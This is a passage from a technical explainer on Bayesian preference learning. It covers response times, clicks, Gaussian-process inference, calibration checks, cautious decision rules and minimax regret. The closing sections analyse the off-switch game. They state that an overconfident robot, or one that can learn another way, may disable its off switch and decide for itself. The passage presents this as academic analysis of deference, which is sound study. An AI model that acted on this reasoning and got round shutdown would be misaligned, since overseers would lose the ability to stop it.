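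Repeating a question helps because the frequency of each answer indicates how strongly the user prefers one option. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that comparisons with logit noise can reveal more than noiseless ones. A traveller who never errs picks A over C every time, whether A is slightly or much better, while a traveller with logit noise picks A more often the larger the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If the user errs at a constant rate, the frequencies are the same for large and small gaps. A person asked the same question twice may also just repeat the first answer.

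### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take can supply some of the missing information. Psychologists often describe this with a drift-diffusion model. Evidence for the two options accumulates with random fluctuations, at an average speed equal to the utility difference d, until it reaches a barrier a in favour of one of them. A cautious person has a higher barrier. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas:

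Pr(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × d))

mean decision time = (a / d) × tanh(a × d)

The first formula is the logit model with β = 2a, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also notes. Choices alone again reveal only the product a × d. But if we code a choice of x as +1 and a choice of y as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time is d / a. The product and the ratio together determine a and d.

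Two of the travellers who pick A over B 73% of the time differ in how long they take to decide. The one with w = 0.75 and β = 2 has a barrier of 1 and a utility difference of 0.5, which gives a mean decision time of 0.92. The one with w = 0.6 and β = 5 has a barrier of 2.5 and a utility difference of 0.2, which gives a mean of 5.78, more than six times as long. The units of time depend on the size chosen for the random fluctuations, which the model assumes is the same in every decision.

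Response times help most when preferences are strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips all look alike, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times reduced mistakes in identifying the best option. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the same idea to reward models, using response time as a sign of how strongly someone prefers one response to another. But a slow answer may also mean that the user was reading a long description or was interrupted.

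Pooling the answers of many people creates a further identification problem. Suppose 70% of travellers prefer A to B by 0.2 and 30% prefer B by 0.6, all with β = 5. Together they will pick A 53% of the time, so a single logit model fitted to everyone's choices favours A, even though their average utility is 0.04 higher for B. Collecting more choices would not correct this. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that response times make it possible to recover the average, even if each anonymous person answers only once. Their main result assumes that everyone has the same barrier. On simulated data and on a dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards, their method did about as well as one given the barrier, while the choice-only method stopped improving before it reached the right answer. The standard datasets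 for training language models on human preferences don't yet record response times.

### Ratings, clicks and rankings

Ratings are an imperfect measure of strength of preference because people use rating scales differently. One guest gives hotel A five stars and hotel C four, while another gives them three and two. Averaging the stars would treat the first guest as keener on both hotels, even though the second may be a stricter rater. A common remedy is to keep only the order, so that both guests count as preferring A to C. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) describes this conversion as one of several ways to obtain rankings. Keeping only the order discards any information in the size of the gap. A response model with a separate average and spread for each user would keep some of that information, but it needs several ratings per user.

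With clicks, the system has to separate what people like from what they see. A simple response model calculates the probability of a click as the probability that the user looks at an item times the probability that they click on it once they have looked. If 90% of users look at the top hotel and 27% click on it, then 30% of those who looked clicked. If only 30% look at the fifth hotel and 12% click on it, the rate is 40%. The fifth hotel is more attractive, though it gets less than half as many clicks. Failing to click on an item far down the page is very weak evidence against it, because the user may never have looked at it.

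To correct for unequal exposure, Chen and colleagues estimate how likely customers are to notice each item, then weight each comparison between two items by one over the product of their probabilities. A comparison between items that 80% and 10% of customers notice gets a weight of 12.5, and one between items that 80% and 50% notice gets 2.5. On data from an online wine retailer, their method predicted purchases better than recommending popular wines did, especially for wines the customer had not bought before.

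Exposure is hard to measure in the retailer's data. Chen and colleagues assume that a customer who bought one category of wine and not another prefers the first, although the customer may never have come across the second. Their method counts a pair as observed whenever such a comparison exists, so its estimates of exposure depend on what people bought. Weighting of this kind can't fully determine whether customers didn't notice a wine or didn't want it.

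The order of clicks carries more information than the clicks alone, provided that people click on their favourites first. Wei and Liu tested their method, described earlier, on a simulated investor choosing among 463 stocks, eight at a time, for 580 rounds. In some tests, they introduced errors into the click sequences by randomly swapping two clicks, adding one or removing one. Without errors, the method's top eight stocks were on average about one place away from their true positions. When half the sequences contained an error, they were about two places away, compared with 19 for the best competing method that learned from clicks.

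Wei and Liu handle errors by letting the estimate violate some comparisons for a penalty. They make the penalty larger when the current estimate puts the two stocks far apart, reasoning that people are less likely to confuse them. But the penalty depends only on the size of the gap, so it is also large for violating a comparison that came from an accidental click on a stock the system rates much worse. The simulated investor read every list in full, so the tests don't show how well the method would work for people who mostly click near the top.

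A full ranking contains several choices. In the version of the logit model known as the exploded logit, the user first picks the best option from the whole set, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For the ranking A, C, B, the likelihood is

Pr(A from {A, B, C}) × Pr(C from {B, C})

With β = 5, this ranking raises the mean of w to 0.729, compared with 0.681 for the single choice of A over B. Chen and colleagues instead break rankings into pairs and multiply the pairs' probabilities. This is convenient with large datasets but counts some evidence twice, because A over B already follows from A over C and C over B. In the hotel example, the mean would rise to 0.751, and the probability of w = 0.8 would be 0.84 instead of 0.78.

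### Demonstrations and hidden choice sets

A system that sees what a person did, but not what else they could have done, may assume the wrong set of alternatives, as Jeon and colleagues warn. Suppose the assistant sees from past bookings that a traveller once stayed at A. If B was also available, the booking is evidence about w, and β = 5 gives the same mean of 0.681 as before. If B and C were full, every traveller would have booked A, and the mean should stay at 0.5. An assistant that wrongly assumes B was available will treat the booking as a preference for A over B and book A next time.

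A demonstration is a sequence of such choices, since the person picks an action in every state they reach. The usual response model applies the logit formula to each action's long-run value, which includes the rewards it makes possible later. Demonstrations are therefore rich in information, but it is harder to tell which reward lies behind an action. Skalse and colleagues show that some reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited demonstrations and a known β. For example, two reward functions may differ only in that one adds a bonus for each step towards a destination and an equal penalty for each step back (with an adjustment if later rewards count for less). The extra bonuses and penalties from any detour cancel out, so they don't affect which route is best.

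This ambiguity matters only if the system has to act in new surroundings, because all the remaining reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the original ones. For example, a commuter who always takes a train that is late one day in ten reveals how much they value taking that train on average, but not how much they mind being late. Their behaviour here therefore doesn't show whether they would still take the train in a city where it is late every other day. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result and suggest collecting data in several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

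### What wording adds to a choice

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) argue in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* that the wording of a request can reveal more about a user's preferences than the option it identifies. For example, a user might say "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the most expensive. A system that treated the request only as a choice of that flight over the others might infer that the user likes expensive flights. But the user could have said "the expensive flight", so mentioning the airline instead suggests that the airline mattered more.

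Their response model combines two reasons for saying something:

Pr(words | u, options) = α × Pr(words | the flight the user wants) + (1 − α) × Pr(words | u)

The first term covers words that help the listener find the right flight, and the second covers words that describe the user's preferences. Only the first term counts at α = 1, and only the second at α = 0. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5.

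They tested the model on a game in which one person was assigned preferences over eight flight features and had to get a partner to book the right flights. The models used the requests to predict the best flight in new sets of three, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Evidence the model used | Accuracy on new flights |
|---|---|
| Only the flight the user asked for | 52.8% |
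| Only the wording | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Wording alone did better than the choice alone, and combining them added a little more. Early in a conversation, the words were especially useful because people mentioned what they cared about most. Choices became relatively more useful later, because requests tended to repeat the same features while each new choice still gave evidence about all eight. A model that used the more reliable source each time would have reached 62.9%, so there was room for a better rule than a fixed α.

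These scores come from favourable conditions. Lin and colleagues evaluated the models on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, and the players were describing assigned preferences. People planning their own travel may be less clear about what they want. Even in the game, it was often unclear whether a phrase like "the cheap JetBlue flight" expressed a liking for JetBlue or just identified one flight on the list. Telling these apart requires a model of how people talk, just as interpreting a click requires a model of what the person looked at.

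## Computing the posterior and checking its calibration

Given a prior and a response model, Bayes' rule determines the posterior, but calculating it can be difficult because the rule's denominator sums over every candidate utility function. With three kinds of traveller, the denominator is a sum of three products, but with a continuous range of candidates it is an integral that often has no exact formula.

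### Exact updates

The most direct method is to list candidate values on a grid and update the probability of each one. Suppose the hotel assistant considers 101 equally likely values of w, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. If the traveller picks A over B, the logit model with β = 5 gives a posterior mean of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the original three values. A grid works with any prior and any response model, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Five independent weights at the same resolution would need about 10.5 billion points.

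Updating the posterior takes much less computation when ratings have Gaussian errors. Suppose the prior for an option's utility is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the user's rating has an error variance of 1. The posterior's precision (one divided by its variance) is the sum of the prior's and the rating's precisions, 1 + 1 = 2, so its variance is 0.5. Its mean is the average of the prior mean and the rating, weighted by their precisions, so a rating of 1 gives a mean of 0.5. A second rating of 1 would bring the mean to 0.67 and the variance to 0.33. The variance after each rating doesn't depend on the user's answer, so a designer can calculate in advance how many ratings are needed to reach a given level of certainty.

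Yes-or-no answers don't fit this formula. If a user says whether an outcome is worth more than 0.5, as in Boutilier's gamble questions, the answer cuts the Gaussian at 0.5 and changes the weights of the two pieces. If each piece had a probability of 0.5 and the user errs 10% of the time, a "yes" raises the upper piece's probability to 0.9 and lowers the other's to 0.1. The number of pieces doubles with each answer and passes a million after 20. Boutilier suggests keeping the exact pieces until there are too many, then fitting a smaller mixture to them.

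### Learning from comparisons with a Gaussian process

Comparisons cause the same difficulty for Gaussian processes, the flexible priors described earlier. The standard solution comes from *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005). It is still used, for example in *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) to match users with language models.

The method starts with a prior over the utilities of all the options. For the three hotels, each utility has prior mean 0 and variance 1. The correlations, calculated earlier for ℓ = 0.5, are 0.35 between C and each of the other two hotels, and 0.02 between A and B. The traveller's choices follow the probit model, where s is again the size of the error in a comparison.

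Multiplying the Gaussian prior by this probability gives a lopsided posterior, so it is no longer Gaussian. Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, replacing the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak, with a spread that matches how sharply the posterior curves there. They prove that finding the peak is a convex problem, so an optimizer can't get stuck on a lower peak.

If s = 1 and the traveller picks A over C, the estimates are 0.30 for A, −0.30 for C and −0.15 for B. B's estimate falls although the choice didn't include B, because B is more similar to C than to A.

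To predict another choice between A and C, the method combines the error in the traveller's answers with the uncertainty about their utilities:

Pr(A over C) = Φ(m / √(s² + v))

Here m is the estimated utility difference, 0.60, and v is its posterior variance, 0.79. The prediction is 67%, but it would be 72% if we left out v and treated the estimate as certain.

Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options compared, so twice as many options take about eight times as long. Extra comparisons between the same options add much less time. Benavoli (2024) says in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that summarizing the data with a smaller set of representative points can make the growth linear. Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, extend the prior to features of users as well as options, so earlier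 users' answers inform the estimates for a new user.

### Choosing an approximation

The Laplace approximation works reasonably well for a traveller who often makes mistakes, but poorly for one who rarely does. This table shows three versions of the posterior for the utility difference between A and C after the traveller picks A once.

| Error, s | Method | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Probability that A is better |
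|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | 0.68 | 0.91 | 77% |
| 1 | Laplace | 0.60 | 0.89 | 75% |
| 1 | Expectation propagation | 0.68 | 0.91 | 77% |
| 0.1 | Exact | 0.90 | 0.69 | 97% |
| 0.1 | Laplace | 0.25 | 0.43 | 72% |
| 0.1 | Expectation propagation | 0.90 | 0.69 | 90% |

When s = 0.1, the choice nearly rules out negative differences but leaves large positive ones possible. The posterior peaks near zero, far from its mean, and a Gaussian centred at the peak puts 28% of its probability on C being better.

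Expectation propagation instead gives each answer its own Gaussian approximation, chosen to match the mean and variance that the answer's exact likelihood would produce, and revises these approximations one at a time until they stop changing. With a single answer, it gives the exact mean and variance but misses the posterior's lopsided shape. *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Guo and Sanner, 2010) uses a method of this family, based on the TrueSkill system for rating game players, to update beliefs fast enough for live conversations.

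Variational methods pick the distribution closest to the posterior from a convenient family. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the popular mean-field version, which treats groups of unknowns as independent. This can understate or overstate the uncertainty. For example, if two weights each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, a mean-field Gaussian gives each a standard deviation of 0.6. Their sum and difference then both have a standard deviation of 0.85, but the true values are 1.90 for the sum and 0.63 for the difference. Whether the system is overconfident therefore depends on which combination of weights separates the options.

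Sampling methods draw many utility functions from the posterior, so a system can estimate any quantity by averaging over the draws. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data Via Multi-Modal Surrogate Models* (2026) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces each draw by modifying the previous one. This method can also sample settings such as ℓ, which the Laplace recipe usually fixes at their best-fitting values.

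For probit comparisons, the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, which can be sampled efficiently. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) found the Laplace approximation much worse than the exact posterior under the same prior and settings. In *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020), the exact posterior also outperformed Laplace and expectation propagation at choosing what to ask and finding the best option. Large neural reward models need cruder approximations, such as ensembles.

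### Exact look-ahead and many dimensions

Before asking a question, a system may want to know how each possible answer would change its estimates. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula for this step, which earlier methods had approximated. They noticed that a traveller picks A over C exactly when the utility difference plus a random error is positive. Conditioning a Gaussian on that inequality gives a skewed distribution with a known mean. With s = 1, the mean utility of any option x after the traveller picks A becomes

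old mean + [φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] × Cov(u(x), u(A) − u(C)) / √(v + 1)

where v is the variance of the utility difference before the answer, τ is its mean divided by √(v + 1), and φ is the normal density. For the hotels, the formula gives 0.34 for A, −0.34 for C and −0.18 for B, all somewhat further from zero than the Laplace estimates.

Wu and Gardner used the formula to choose questions on six test functions with two to seven dimensions. When simulated users got 10% of comparisons among the top options wrong, their method beat the alternatives on five of the six functions. It remained competitive when users got 30% wrong. In a separate test with error-free answers, it ended 0.0191 below the best possible utility, while a simpler rule ended 0.0182 below. It did slightly worse because it still modeled answers as noisy. The formula is exact only for the next answer, because it starts from a variational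 approximation of the posterior.

Searching the whole space becomes inefficient with dozens of dimensions. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) concentrates comparisons around promising options. It tests this approach on artificial functions with 8 to 96 dimensions and simulated robots with 33 and 102 control parameters. Local search worked best on complicated functions with many dimensions, while global methods remained competitive on smooth ones. Local search was not consistently faster. On a 32-dimensional function, the four local methods took between 12 and 15,556 seconds, and the three global methods that model the user's utility took between 20 and 7,550 seconds.

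Two of the local methods use the slope of the estimated utility function, and one of these also uses its curvature. Menn and colleagues prove that errors in the slope and curvature come from the gap between the posterior's peak and its mean, and warn that curvature can be more sensitive to this gap. The method that used curvature still did well in most of their tests, usually better than the slope-only method.

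The results are weak evidence about human users, because none took part. The 102-parameter robot runs began with 510 random trials and continued for 1,020 more, far too many to put to a person as questions. Local search also became less reliable without a good starting point. *DT-PBO* (2025) reduces computation by using a decision tree to sort options into groups and estimating one utility per group. On eight test functions, it was competitive with Gaussian processes and much faster.

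### Missing knowledge and variable behaviour

A prediction that a traveller has a 50% chance of picking A over B may reflect ignorance about the traveller (epistemic uncertainty) or a traveller who really does choose A half the time (aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove). *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) defines the epistemic part as the uncertainty that would disappear after seeing unlimited answers from the person.

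If p is the traveller's long-run rate of picking A, the variance of the next choice splits into two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first part is aleatoric and the second epistemic. With no data and a uniform prior over p, the prediction is 50% and the epistemic part is a third of the total. After 100 choices, 50 of them for A, the prediction is still 50%, but the epistemic part is only 1%. If the next choice were A, the prediction would rise to 67% in the first case but only to 50.5% in the second. An assistant that stored only the 50% could not distinguish the first case, where another question would be informative, from the second, where it would be nearly useless.

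An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, apply this distinction to home assistants that act without being asked. They argue that an assistant should ask about this user's preference if it is guessing from other people's habits. If it has plenty of evidence that the user's choices vary, in their view it shouldn't keep asking, and it might take a likely, easily reversed action. The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence that people would prefer such an assistant.

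An assistant can also sometimes keep learning when the variation in a user's choices looks aleatoric. If a traveller picks A for work trips and B for holidays, their choices look random to an assistant that doesn't record the purpose of the trip. Asking about the purpose will help, but observing more bookings without it won't. What counts as irreducible therefore depends on what the model includes. More generally, *JUCAL* (2026) suggests collecting more examples when epistemic uncertainty dominates, and perhaps measuring more features of each example when aleatoric uncertainty does. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further, arguing that the division between the two is itself contradictory and that designers should derive their measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand.

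The cause of the variation also matters when the assistant books a hotel. Under the logit model, someone who picks A half the time is indifferent, so either hotel will do. But if the traveller takes two kinds of trip and prefers a different hotel for each, an assistant that ignores the trip's purpose will book the wrong one about half the time.

### Testing the posterior on simulated users

A posterior is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the things it predicts turn out to be true. One test is to compute a 90% credible interval for each of many users, which is a range that has a 90% probability of containing the user's true utility under the posterior. About 90% of these intervals should contain the true utility.

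Real users' true utilities are unknown, so the test usually needs simulated ones. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) describe a general procedure in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. The tester draws a utility function from the prior, simulates answers with the response model, and runs the inference algorithm on them. The tester then records where the true utility ranks among samples from the resulting posterior, and repeats this many times. Every rank is equally likely if the algorithm is correct, but the true value falls at the extremes too often if the posteriors are too narrow.

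Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, use the results to correct the intervals as well as to check them. In one test, they made the standard deviation of a Gaussian posterior three times too small, so a nominal 95% interval contained the truth only 49% of the time. Their correction widened the intervals by a factor of 3.08, close to the correct factor of 3. In a standard problem about the effects of coaching in eight schools, intervals from a variational method needed widening by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.6. Part of that widening compensated for off-centre estimates, making the intervals more likely to contain the truth without correcting the estimates themselves.

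Passing the check doesn't guarantee good intervals for each user, because even an exact posterior is calibrated only on average over the prior. In the earlier rating example, with one rating per user, a 95% interval contains the truth 99% of the time for users whose true utility is 0, 78% of the time for users at 2, and 41% of the time for users at 3. The average is still 95% because most simulated users are near 0.

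The usual version of the check also can't detect an algorithm that ignores the answers and returns the prior every time, as Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*. Such an algorithm's intervals contain the truth at the stated rate, but they never get narrower, however many answers the user gives. The remedy is to rank quantities that depend on both the utility function and the answers, such as the probability of the observed answers under each sampled utility function.

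To check calibration for one particular user's answers, *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) uses that user's current posterior as the new prior, both for drawing the simulated utilities and for running the inference. Cai and colleagues showed that drawing the utilities from the posterior but running the inference with the original prior makes even a correct algorithm look wrong. In the example with a rating of 1, correcting for this apparent error would wrongly move the mean from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduce the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61.

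All these checks run on users simulated from the model's own assumptions, so they can find errors in the computation but can't show whether the model fits real people.

### Predicting choices and predicting decision loss

A tester can use real choices to test the assumptions themselves. The tester hides some of each user's choices, predicts them from the rest, and checks whether options given a 70% chance are chosen about 70% of the time. But a model can pass this test and still be badly overconfident about a decision.

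Suppose the three kinds of traveller in the hotel example are equally common and choose according to the logit model with β = 5. One assistant has the correct prior, and another is certain that every traveller has w = 0.5. Both predict that 50% of travellers will pick A over B. For A over C, the first predicts 41% and the second 38%, and detecting this difference reliably would take about 1,000 travellers making one choice each. Both assistants book C, but the second expects a decision loss of zero when its actual average loss is 0.133.

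Asking each traveller to choose between A and B twice exposes the error much faster. The first assistant predicts that 39% will pick A both times, because someone who has picked A once probably cares about price. The second predicts 25%, as with two tosses of a fair coin. About 50 travellers would be enough to distinguish the two predictions.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) makes the general case for testing such joint predictions. In one example, a service recommends two films to a viewer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. Two of the available films each appeal strongly to one type but not to the other, so each has a 50% chance of appealing to the viewer. Two milder films each have a 62% chance. If the service chooses the films with the highest individual probabilities, it recommends the two milder ones, and the viewer will dislike both about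 13% of the time. Recommending the two films that each appeal strongly to one type would please nearly every viewer.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that perfect predictions of single outcomes can lead to decisions no better than random guesses. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found clear differences between learning methods once it scored their joint predictions of ten outcomes. Wen and colleagues bound the loss from acting on an approximate joint prediction. If results are scored from 0 to 1 and depend only on the outcomes predicted, the average loss is at most √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the approximation is from the exact posterior's prediction. A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the expected loss from the approximation to 0.2.

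The most direct test compares expected and actual decision loss. For each user, the tester records the expected loss when the system stops asking, then calculates the actual loss from the user's true utilities. Among decisions with an expected loss of about 0.05, the actual loss should also average about 0.05. If it averages 0.15, a rule that stops asking when the expected loss falls below 0.05 will stop too soon, however well the model predicts choices. With real people, answers from a long interview can stand in for the true utilities, as the 51 women's complete answers did in the prenatal-testing study. Errors in those answers then also affect the measured loss.

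## Choosing an action: recommend, hedge or let the user decide

As in the first hotel example, an assistant making a single booking to maximize expected utility needs only the posterior mean of w, because the hotel formula is linear in w. After the traveller picks A over B, with β = 5, the three kinds of traveller have posterior probabilities of 0.032, 0.333 and 0.635. The mean of w is then 0.681, so the assistant books A, which is best whenever the mean is above 0.6.

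The same holds for long sequences of actions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a reinforcement-learning agent can replace a distribution over reward functions with their average and behave exactly the same, as long as it can't learn more about the reward.

Using the mean of a parameter can lead to a poor choice when utility isn't linear in that parameter. Suppose a traveller's ideal distance from the city centre is equally likely to be 0 or 10 km. A hotel 5 km out matches the average ideal but may not suit the traveller in either case. The assistant has to average each hotel's utility over the two possible ideals instead of averaging the ideals themselves.

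The spread of the posterior starts to matter if the assistant can learn from one booking before making the next, as Thompson sampling and similar methods do. It also matters if the assistant can show several hotels at once. For example, offering A and C together would be worth 0.727 if the traveller always picked the better one. Even for a single booking, the spread matters if the assistant is designed to guard against bad outcomes or can hand the decision back to the traveller.

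### Four decision rules

An assistant can be cautious in several ways. It can subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each hotel's expected utility, or compare the hotels by their worst possible utility. It can also use minimax regret. The regret of a booking is its decision loss for one particular kind of traveller, and minimax regret picks the hotel whose largest regret is smallest. With the posterior above, the standard deviation of w is 0.165, and the rules give these results:

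| Rule | A | B | C | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.681 | 0.319 | 0.6 | A |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.516 | 0.154 | 0.6 | C |
| Worst-case utility | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | C |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | C |

The main argument for expected utility comes from the gamble scale. On that scale, booking A is as good as a 68.1% chance of the best possible hotel, and booking C is as good as a 60% chance. The travellers' utilities already include any dislike of risk. If the posterior is right, an assistant that books C gives up an average of 0.081 of utility per booking.

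One reason for caution is that the posterior may be wrong. A is the better booking only if β is above about 1.83, and the assistant may never have measured β. C is worth 0.6 to every kind of traveller whatever β is. Even if the posterior is right, 36.5% of these travellers would be better off in C than in A. A bad booking can also do damage that the hotel formula leaves out, such as making the traveller give up on the assistant. A designer who anticipates these problems can average over β, include the damage in the utilities and then maximize expected utility, so cautious rules are more useful against mistakes nobody anticipated.

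Each cautious rule has weaknesses. The size of the standard-deviation penalty is arbitrary, and here the assistant would go back to A if it subtracted less than 0.49 standard deviations. The penalty also counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk. Suppose a hotel is worth 0.6 to nine travellers in ten and 1 to the tenth. Its mean is 0.64 and its standard deviation is 0.12, so subtracting one standard deviation gives a score of 0.52. The assistant would book C, even though this hotel is never worse than C. Some methods of training language models subtract a similar penalty from a reward model's scores.

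The worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so the assistant would book C even if only one traveller in a million had w = 0.2. The rule is also sensitive to an arbitrary feature of the utility scale. If every utility under w = 0.8 were 0.7 lower, the worst cases would be 0.1 for A and −0.1 for C, and the assistant would book A. This shift would not change the choice under expected utility or minimax regret.

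### Minimax regret without a prior

Minimax regret needs only a set of possible utility functions, U, with no probabilities attached. The largest regret of option x is

MR(x) = max over u in U of [ max over y of u(y) − u(x) ]

where y runs over all the available options. In the hotel example, A's regrets for the three kinds of traveller are 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and C's are 0.2, 0 and 0.2. Averaging these with the posterior gives 0.052 for A and 0.133 for C, so an assistant minimizing average regret would book A, as it would under expected utility. The caution comes from looking only at the largest regret.

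*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) proposes minimax regret for systems that have no trustworthy prior. The system starts with upper and lower bounds on the parameters of the utility function and tightens them as the user answers questions. Suppose the hotel assistant knows only that w lies between some lower bound and 1. With a lower bound of 0, it books C, whose largest regret is 0.4. It switches to A once the lower bound passes 0.3. A Bayesian assistant with a uniform prior over the same range would switch at 0.2, so minimax regret needs only slightly more evidence in this case.

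The difference is much greater when users make mistakes. If travellers never err, picking A over B rules out w = 0.2. A's largest regret then falls to 0.1, while C's is still 0.2, so the assistant books A. Under the logit model, no answer rules out any value of w, so the assistant would still book C even if the traveller picked A over B a hundred times. The assistant could discard hypotheses with a probability below some threshold, such as 5%, but then it would need a prior again.

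Boutilier and colleagues argue that bounds are easier to obtain and maintain than a prior over complex utility functions, and make computation more manageable. A decision's maximum regret also limits its expected loss under any prior that respects the bounds. Some clients want this guarantee. Boutilier and colleagues report that procurement clients objected to automated elicitation that could miss savings, even if the odds of that were low.

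One objection is that an option the assistant doesn't choose can change its decision. Suppose only C and a new hotel, E, are available, and E has a price score of 0.8 and a location score of 0.35. The largest regret is 0.11 for C and 0.16 for E, so the assistant books C. If A then becomes available, C's largest regret rises to 0.2, because A is better than C by that amount for a traveller with w = 0.8. E's largest regret stays at 0.16 and A's is 0.4, so the assistant now books E instead of C, even though it has learned nothing new about the traveller.

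Another objection is that the rule is too cautious. Boutilier and colleagues reply that a system can ask questions until the largest possible regret is small, at which point caution gives up little utility. They tested this on simulated users whose true utilities lay within the initial bounds. In a car-rental problem with 150 utility parameters, the largest possible regret fell from about 18% of the best option's utility to below 2% after 80 questions. In a real-estate problem, it fell from 40% to under 5% after about 120 questions.

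*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) uses questions that mostly concern a few attributes at a time. On a car-rental problem with 378 parameters, regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Only the strategies that also included questions about complete cars or apartments reduced regret to zero.

These results show that the guarantees can become tight, but the simulated users answered every question correctly. One wrong answer from a real user could exclude their true utility function and invalidate the guarantee. Eighty questions is also far too many for a hotel booking, although Boutilier and colleagues consider even 160 reasonable for high-stakes decisions. For a short interaction with an error-prone user, a rough prior will often be more useful than a strict guarantee.

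### The off-switch game

An assistant that is unsure what the user wants can propose an action and let the user decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse this choice in the off-switch game. A robot can act immediately, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the user either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The user knows what the action is worth to them, but the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth 0.

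Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +1 to the user with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a user who never errs | 0.6 |
| Wait for a user who errs with probability e | 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e |

Waiting is better than acting if e is below 0.4, the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. More generally, if the action is good with probability p above 0.5, the robot should wait when e is less than 1 − p, because the user is then less likely to be wrong than the robot.

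Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for an error-free user to decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns from the user's decision whether the action is worth taking and, as with Howard's clairvoyant, free information can't make a decision worse on average. A robot that is already certain of the user's utility learns nothing from the user's decision, so if it thinks the user might make a mistake, it does better by disabling the off switch.

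Deference also depends on the robot treating the user's decision as evidence. If the robot models the off switch as being triggered at random, waiting gives it a mixture of acting and switching off, which can't be better than the better of the two.

For a user who makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting when the robot's belief about the action's utility, U, is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

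gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(override)

Here π(U) is the probability that the user lets the action go ahead, π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U, and an override is a user decision that differs from the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit from users being more likely to stop worse actions. The second term is the loss that overrides would cause if they were unrelated to U.

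With μ = 0.2, σ = 1 and a user who follows the logit model with β = 5, waiting is worth about 0.28 more than acting. If σ is 0.1, waiting is worth about 0.05 less than acting, because the robot is already fairly sure that the action is good and the user would still stop it 28% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

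### Why deference can fail

The robot has less incentive to defer as it learns. In the +1 or −1 example, if p rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the gain from consulting even a perfect user falls from 0.4 to 0.01. An interruption that lowers the user's utility by 0.02 is then no longer worthwhile. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, since it would rarely make a mistake. But an overconfident robot would also skip consulting the user, and it would make mistakes more often than its estimate of p implies.

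In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. The loss from excessive uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. The model assumes that the robot can learn about the utility only from the user's decision. If the robot could learn in another way, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

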